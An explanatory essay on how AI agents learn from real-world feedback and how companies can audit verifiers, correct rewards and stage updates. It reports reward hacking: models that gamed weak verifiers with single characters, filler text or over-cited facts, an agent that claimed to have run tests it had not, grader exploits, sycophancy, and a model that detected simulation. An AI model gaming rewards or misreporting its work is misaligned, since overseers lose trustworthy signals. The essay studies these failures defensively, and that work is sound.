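The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make the optimistic case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI is running out of useful human data in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that further progress will come from agents' own experience. They want rewards to reflect consequences in the world, such as profit or exam results, instead of a person's opinion of an action before its results are known. Human reports also count if they describe consequences, such as whether a cake tasted good. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

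Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, argue that language models "have no way to successfully navigate wicked learning environments". In their view, these models have something like the procedural memory behind piano playing, which suits repeated patterns but not changing rules or ambiguous feedback. The models retain nothing between sessions, retraining overwrites older skills, and continuous retraining costs too much. When a shopper leaves after seeing a recommendation, the model can't distinguish whether the shopper was dissatisfied or distracted. Wheeler and Jeunen propose a separate module that keeps several hypotheses about each user and continues to test them, while the language model only writes the messages.

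Later developments have weakened the technical part of this argument. Cursor can release a retrained coding agent about every five hours, and external notes have helped agents carry lessons between sessions. Xi and colleagues trained a model in one environment after another with little loss of earlier skills. The forecasting results also count against the claim, because a language model learned better judgment from events that were new to it, uncertain and slow to resolve. Forecasting looks wicked by Wheeler and Jeunen's description, but it can still be kind in Hogarth and colleagues' framework, as long as the questions and recorded outcomes match those the agent will meet later.

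The concern about ambiguous feedback has held up better. Most models in SMB Bench, for example, earned less than a fixed buying rule. Wheeler and Jeunen's separate module might help an agent that has stopped trying a good option, since the module would keep testing alternatives. It wouldn't help with a misleading metric, because if the company records every silent customer as satisfied, the module will learn the same wrong lesson the language model would have.

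Silver and Sutton's case is strongest in formal proof, where every attempt gets an accurate verdict. Elsewhere, learning from consequences is often better than learning from opinions, but it isn't enough by itself, since the typhoid physician was also learning from real consequences. Silver and Sutton expect that people's reactions can correct a badly chosen reward as the agent learns. That is plausible only for harms that people notice and report, and customers sometimes leave without reporting anything.

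## Repair the feedback and keep checking it

Most deployment settings fail at least one of these checks, but a company can repair many of the faults. The table lists four repairs in the order a team would usually apply them. Auditing comes first because a team that changes its verifier before measuring it can't tell whether the change helped.

| Repair | What it fixes | What it costs | What it leaves unsolved |
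|---|---|---|---|
| Audit random samples of accepted work | Wrong work that passes unnoticed | Expert time, again after every update | Errors that the reviewers also miss |
| Review a random share of cases without feedback | Gaps that depend on the agent's choices | Expert time, and sometimes a trial of an option the agent ruled out | Wide uncertainty in small samples |
| Change the verifier or the reward | Errors with a known cause | Engineering, computing time and some rejected good work | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
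| Limit what each update can do | Damage from errors that get through | Slower learning | The errors themselves |

### Audit random samples of accepted work

Training records can't show how much of the accepted work is wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this by comparing a case where every answer the verifier accepts is right with one where some are wrong. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so the rewards and updates are too, and no analysis of them can tell the cases apart. Measuring the errors requires new information about which answers are right.

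An audit adds it by checking random passes with a better method. If a share $r$ of all passes is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random passes is $(1-r)^n$. For a share of 1% and a sample of 300, this is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

A sample of 300 with no errors would therefore be unlikely if 1% or more of the passes were wrong, so the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. One error in the sample raises the limit to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. At 50,000 passes a month, a 1% error rate would still mean 500 wrong passes.

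The sample size needed depends on the error rate and not on the volume of work, as *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing companies that run language models, points out. Its formula also allows for an audit that detects only a share $d$ of the errors:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - rd)}$$

If $r$ is 1%, an audit that catches every error needs a sample of about 300 passes. If reviewers miss half the errors, the audit needs about 600, because a clean sample of 300 would show only that fewer than 2% of passes are wrong.

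The audit should therefore use a method that doesn't share the verifier's weaknesses. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined six validators for AI-written GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. Its audit tested whether a kernel gave correct outputs, did the work itself instead of calling a forbidden library, and reported its full running time. Of the accepted kernels with a conclusive audit result, 51.7% to 66.9% failed, depending on the validator. These aren't normal failure rates, because the collection included specially constructed cases, but several of the faults would never appear in a kernel's output.

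People can also audit a verifier by judging results themselves without seeing its verdicts. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports such an audit of 200 results, half of them wrong. The verifier accepted two of the wrong results and rejected two of the correct ones. With only 100 results of each kind, the true rate of either error could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. But the errors were concentrated in numerical tolerance and geometric equivalence, so the developers know where to look next.

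An audit covers only the version of the agent that produced the sample. Further training makes whatever is rewarded more common, including errors too rare to appear in the last audit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small verifier that did well when tested on a fixed set of answers but failed during training. The model being trained learned to earn rewards with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long meaningless text. The researchers noticed because they sampled 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint and had a stronger model also grade the answers. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring each version twice, once with its training verifier and once with a panel of verifiers it has never encountered.

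A company that updates its agent every five hours, as Cursor can, would need about 1,400 reviews a day to repeat the full audit after each update. It could instead review 60 passes after each update and the full 300 once a week. If the share of wrong passes has risen to 5%, reviewing 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Smaller increases could go unnoticed for a few days, so releasing fewer updates may be better.

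Audit results can also improve training. Moya and colleagues asked a small model to replace a series of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a wrong answer with the right last two digits, and the model had already learned to copy it some of the time. After ordinary group-based training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and trained the model away from the errors they found, 95.2% of its answers were correct.

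Errors in real deployments will be harder to remove than those in this experiment, where the model had one obvious trick and the audit labels were always right. A company that trains on its audit results also needs a separate sample that it never trains on, or it will have no independent measure of the model's errors.

### Review a random share of the cases without feedback

In the earlier refund example, nobody checked the agent's 600 refusals. Suppose the shop now reviews a random 5% of them, or 30 cases. Each reviewed case represents 1/0.05 = 20 refusals. If reviewers find 12 wrong refusals, the estimated number of wrong refusals among all 600 is 12 × 20 = 240.

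Reviewing 30 refusals gives a 95% interval of about 150 to 350 wrong refusals. Together with the checked approvals, this sample narrows the range for the agent's overall accuracy from 36–96% to about 61–81%. Reviewing 120 refusals would narrow the interval for wrong refusals to about 190 to 290, since halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many reviews.

The shop can review some refusals more often than others if it weights the reviewed cases to correct for the difference. If it reviews 20% of refusals above $500 and 5% of the rest, each reviewed case counts as 5 cases in the first group and 20 in the second. Every type of refusal needs some chance of review, because weighting can't make up for a type that reviewers never see. Software should pick the cases after the agent has decided, so that the agent can't behave differently when it expects a review. If the agent trains on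 the weighted cases, a reviewer's mistake may also count 20 times, so the shop should check those labels a second time.

Sometimes an outcome is missing because it never happened, as when the agent withholds a code suggestion and the user can't accept or reject it. The software could show a random 2% of the suggestions it would otherwise withhold and give each result a weight of 50. Users would see a few bad suggestions, which is acceptable for code completion, but the same approach would be too risky for a command that might delete a customer's data.

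An agent's stated confidence can make reviews more efficient even if it is badly calibrated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) sorted answers into groups by confidence, sampled each group at random and weighted the groups by size. In simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on exam questions, 200 human labels gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when larger groups received proportionally more labels. A simple random sample, which ignores confidence, would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Giving every group the same number of labels was worse than either, with an error of 4.6 points.

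A model judge can check far more cases than people can, and a company can correct for its known mistakes:

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{share accepted} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

The earlier test suite passed 27% of all work, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, so the formula gives (0.27 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 20%, the true figure. But people first have to label enough work to measure the judge's two rates. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairings of a judge with the model it judged. Only 6 needed fewer human labels than checking the answers directly, even under ideal assumptions, and none did on questions with images. Model judges are probably more useful for pointing reviewers to likely errors than for replacing the reviewers.

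### Change the verifier or the reward

An audit may show that the feedback needs to change. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. Only seven of the studies they surveyed tested a defense against exploitable false positives during training. The table gives results from their survey.

| Change | Error in the trial | Result | Remaining problem |
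|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the 18 leakiest test suites | Natural gaps in tests | Removed about half of the wrongly rewarded work | Other gaps remain |
| Secure the graders of tool-using agents | Exploits of the grader | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no loss of task success | Each environment needs its own work |
| Have a small model recheck rejected answers | Correct answers rejected | Gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step | Nobody reported the small model's own false positives |
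| Retrain a judge on text that fooled it | False positives discovered during training | Average count fell from 655 to 42, with no collapses | New text still fooled the judge 8.75% to 31% of the time |
| Use a perfect verifier on some training steps | Planted, exploitable errors | Every tenth step turned plateaus into delays; preventing collapse took every second step | The agent kept producing the trigger |

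A company that knows its verifier's error rates can also correct the reward. One method, which *Noise-corrected GRPO* develops for group-based training, estimates how often the verifier gets the reward wrong and adjusts for it. In its simplest form, the corrected reward is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

With the same test suite, a pass earns a reward of 1.06 and a failure earns −0.12. Correct work then earns 0.95 × 1.06 − 0.05 × 0.12 = 1 on average, and wrong work earns 0, as with a perfect verifier. If the verifier is weak, the correction makes individual rewards very noisy. For a verifier that passes 55% of correct work and 45% of wrong work, a pass earns 5.5 and a failure earns −4.5. The trainer has to apply the correction after comparing attempts within a group. If the trainer applies it earlier, the comparison cancels it out, because the correction changes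 every reward in the group by the same formula.

A related correction needs only the false negative rate, which the trainer can estimate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, the correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction failed when wrong reference answers matched the model's mistakes, even when researchers supplied the true error rates. Only better labels helped in that case. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that two advanced methods for stabilizing training did no better than the basic one on truly wrong labels.

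More computing power doesn't reliably help either. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, small models trained on school mathematics with a noisy verifier remained less accurate than models trained with clean feedback, even when they made many more attempts at each problem.

Several judges can do better than one if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three judges accepts 90% of correct work and 20% of wrong work, and the agent is right 20% of the time.

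| Work passes if | TPR | FPR | J | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts it | 90% | 20% | 0.70 | 53% |
| At least two of three accept it | 97% | 10% | 0.87 | 70% |
| All three accept it | 73% | 0.8% | 0.72 | 96% |

A majority vote suits updating weights because it has the highest J, while a unanimous vote suits memory because it gives the fewest wrong passes. Real judges gain less from voting because they make many of the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the votes of nine leading models were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Strict checks also leave many tasks without an accepted solution. Li and colleagues' audit cut the share of faulty kernels among those it selected to 1.6–3.2%, but it approved a kernel for only 26.7% of tasks.

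Combining different kinds of checks is a better way to get independent errors. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes that a small terminal agent made across many tasks, such as claiming to have run tests when it hadn't, and found that eight types accounted for 52.1% of its wrong steps. They then trained the agent starting from points just before such mistakes, and rewarded an attempt only if the tests passed and a model judge detected no repeat of the mistake. In new situations, the agent repeated these mistakes 43% to 57% less often, and the judge's part of the reward added 6.5 points on a separate benchmark. The trial covered bad conduct that tests miss, but not an agent that has learned to fool the judge.

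A verifier that can't be exact should probably be too strict rather than too lenient. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request. They chose this task because a program can calculate which facts determined the decision. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to explain the decision, so the models learned to cite nearly everything. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. With an exact verifier, the true score rose to 0.87.

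For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored work too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored it too harshly. Generous verifiers also did more damage in a second set of experiments, but how much more was very uncertain. The remedy for this flaw is to subtract points for irrelevant facts.

The verifier also needs updating as the agent and its work change. Judges need to be retrained repeatedly on the latest false passes, since new text kept fooling the retrained judges in Gupta and Joshi's survey. But an outdated verifier isn't always harmful. In Arunkumar and colleagues' work, a verifier that lacked a policy rule got 10% of all decisions wrong, but models trained on it did about as well as those trained on the exact verifier, because it still ranked most explanations correctly. A company should therefore check whether an old verifier still ranks better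 work higher, as well as how many of its verdicts are out of date.

Changing the judge won't fix wrong criteria. In another study from the survey, a strong judge applied a medical checklist without the growing errors of a weak one. But judges who didn't use the checklist still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions.

### Limit what each update can do

Some errors will get through anyway, so the company should make each update easy to stop and reverse. Before release, it should test the new version with tests never used in training, including tasks where the agent has to decide whether to act, ask or refuse. The GPT-4o episode showed that these tests should cover the complete update, not just its parts. OpenAI also saw cases where users' stored memories made the model's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The company should therefore test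 an agent that has memory both with realistic memories and with none.

The next step is to release the update to a small, random group of users. Intercom, which trains its customer-service agent Fin on production data, is a useful example. VentureBeat reports that Fin's reinforcement learning uses real resolution outcomes. Fin's product page says the training data comes from past conversations without identifying details and excludes some customers. Intercom reports that its Apex 1.0 model raised one large gaming customer's resolution rate from 68% to 75%. According to OpenAI, in an earlier switch between GPT models, Intercom ran offline tests, then compared resolution rates and customer satisfaction in live A/B tests.

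Using two measures makes sense because a resolution rate can rise when more customers give up. An episode of the podcast Chain of Thought with Intercom's Fergal Reid lists "Why Slower Responses Get More Resolutions" among its topics. Following up on a random sample of "resolved" conversations would show how many customers still had the problem.

A test must also run long enough for delayed failures to appear. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 68% to 70%, a company needs about 8,400 conversations in each group. A busy service can collect that many in a day, long before a customer notices a missing refund. If the early results are good, the company can release the update but keep a small random group on the old version until the later outcomes arrive.

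Rollback has to cover everything the update changed. Restoring only the old weights leaves the faulty version's notes in memory, so the company should save the weights, instructions, verifier and memory together, and record which version wrote each note. It should also practice restoring all four, since OpenAI's rollback took about a day.

A lesson should need separate approval before it enters a memory that many users or agents share. An agent can save one customer's preference for short replies straight to that customer's memory, but a note that refunds never require a receipt should wait until a person, or a process the agent doesn't control, has checked it against the policy and tried it on past cases. The evidence for this step is indirect, since it comes mainly from the experiments in which agents repeated stored mistakes, not from a trial of approval itself.

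### Choose how the agent may learn

The company can now choose whether the agent should learn from a signal automatically, after review, only in simulation, or not at all. It should decide separately for each signal, because one agent may receive both good and bad ones. The questions below are a practical guide and have not been tested.

| Question, in order | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Can someone find out whether a sample of the work was right? | Do not learn from this signal |
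| Does the signal favor right work, even after a search for ways to exploit it? | Do not learn from it until a repair works |
| Can the agent make mistakes in production without serious or irreversible harm? | Learn only in simulation |
| Is the share of wrong passes below a limit set in advance, does every type of case have some chance of review, and can the company undo an update? | Learn after review |

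If every answer is yes, the agent can learn automatically. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide adds two conditions for training the model's weights. The model must already succeed at the task sometimes, and it must not be able to get much reward by guessing. An agent that only approves or refuses refunds can often be right by luck, so the company could also require it to name the policy clause that applies.

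Suppose a shop has a coding agent that fixes bugs, and will allow automatic learning only if fewer than 3% of passes are wrong. Engineers audit 300 random passes and find nine wrong, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 5%. Seven of the nine involve payments. Because the engineers noticed this pattern only after seeing the errors, they audit 300 new passes from the rest of the code. They find two wrong, which gives an upper limit of 2.1%. A strong model also finds no trick that works across tasks.

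| Coding agent's signal | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests outside the payment code | Learn automatically | The error rate is below the limit, and the company can restore the old version |
| Tests of the payment code | Learn only in simulation | A live mistake could charge customers twice, but a simulator can safely delay confirmations |
| Incidents traced to a change | Learn after review | An engineer has to confirm the cause |
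| Edits accepted after a quick look | Do not learn | Acceptance didn't predict later faults in the company's records |

The payment simulator needs to be more realistic than the tests it replaces. The agent's payment code still needs human review before release, partly because a model may detect a simulation, as Cursor's model sometimes did.

Suppose the same shop has a customer-service agent that counts a conversation as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within seven days. Staff contact a random sample of these customers and get answers from 200, of whom 50 still have their problem. Staff also check 300 address changes against what the customers asked for and find no errors.

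| Customer-service agent's signal | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No message for seven days | Do not learn | A quarter of the "resolved" problems remained, and the agent can cause silence by being unhelpful |
| Address changes in the shop's records | Learn automatically | At most about 1% are wrong, and the shop can correct an address before it ships anything |
| Refund decisions | Learn after review | Reviewing 5% of refusals still leaves a wide range of possible error rates |
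| Attempts to take over an account | Learn only in simulation | One live mistake could give a thief access to a customer's account |

The customers who didn't answer may differ from the 200 who did, so the share of unsolved problems could be higher or lower than a quarter. The shop could improve this follow-up by asking a random sample of customers every week whether their problem is solved, and having staff check the answers against its records. The agent could learn from those conversations once they have been reviewed. If the shop replaces the model behind the agent, address changes should also go back to review until the new version has passed its own audit.
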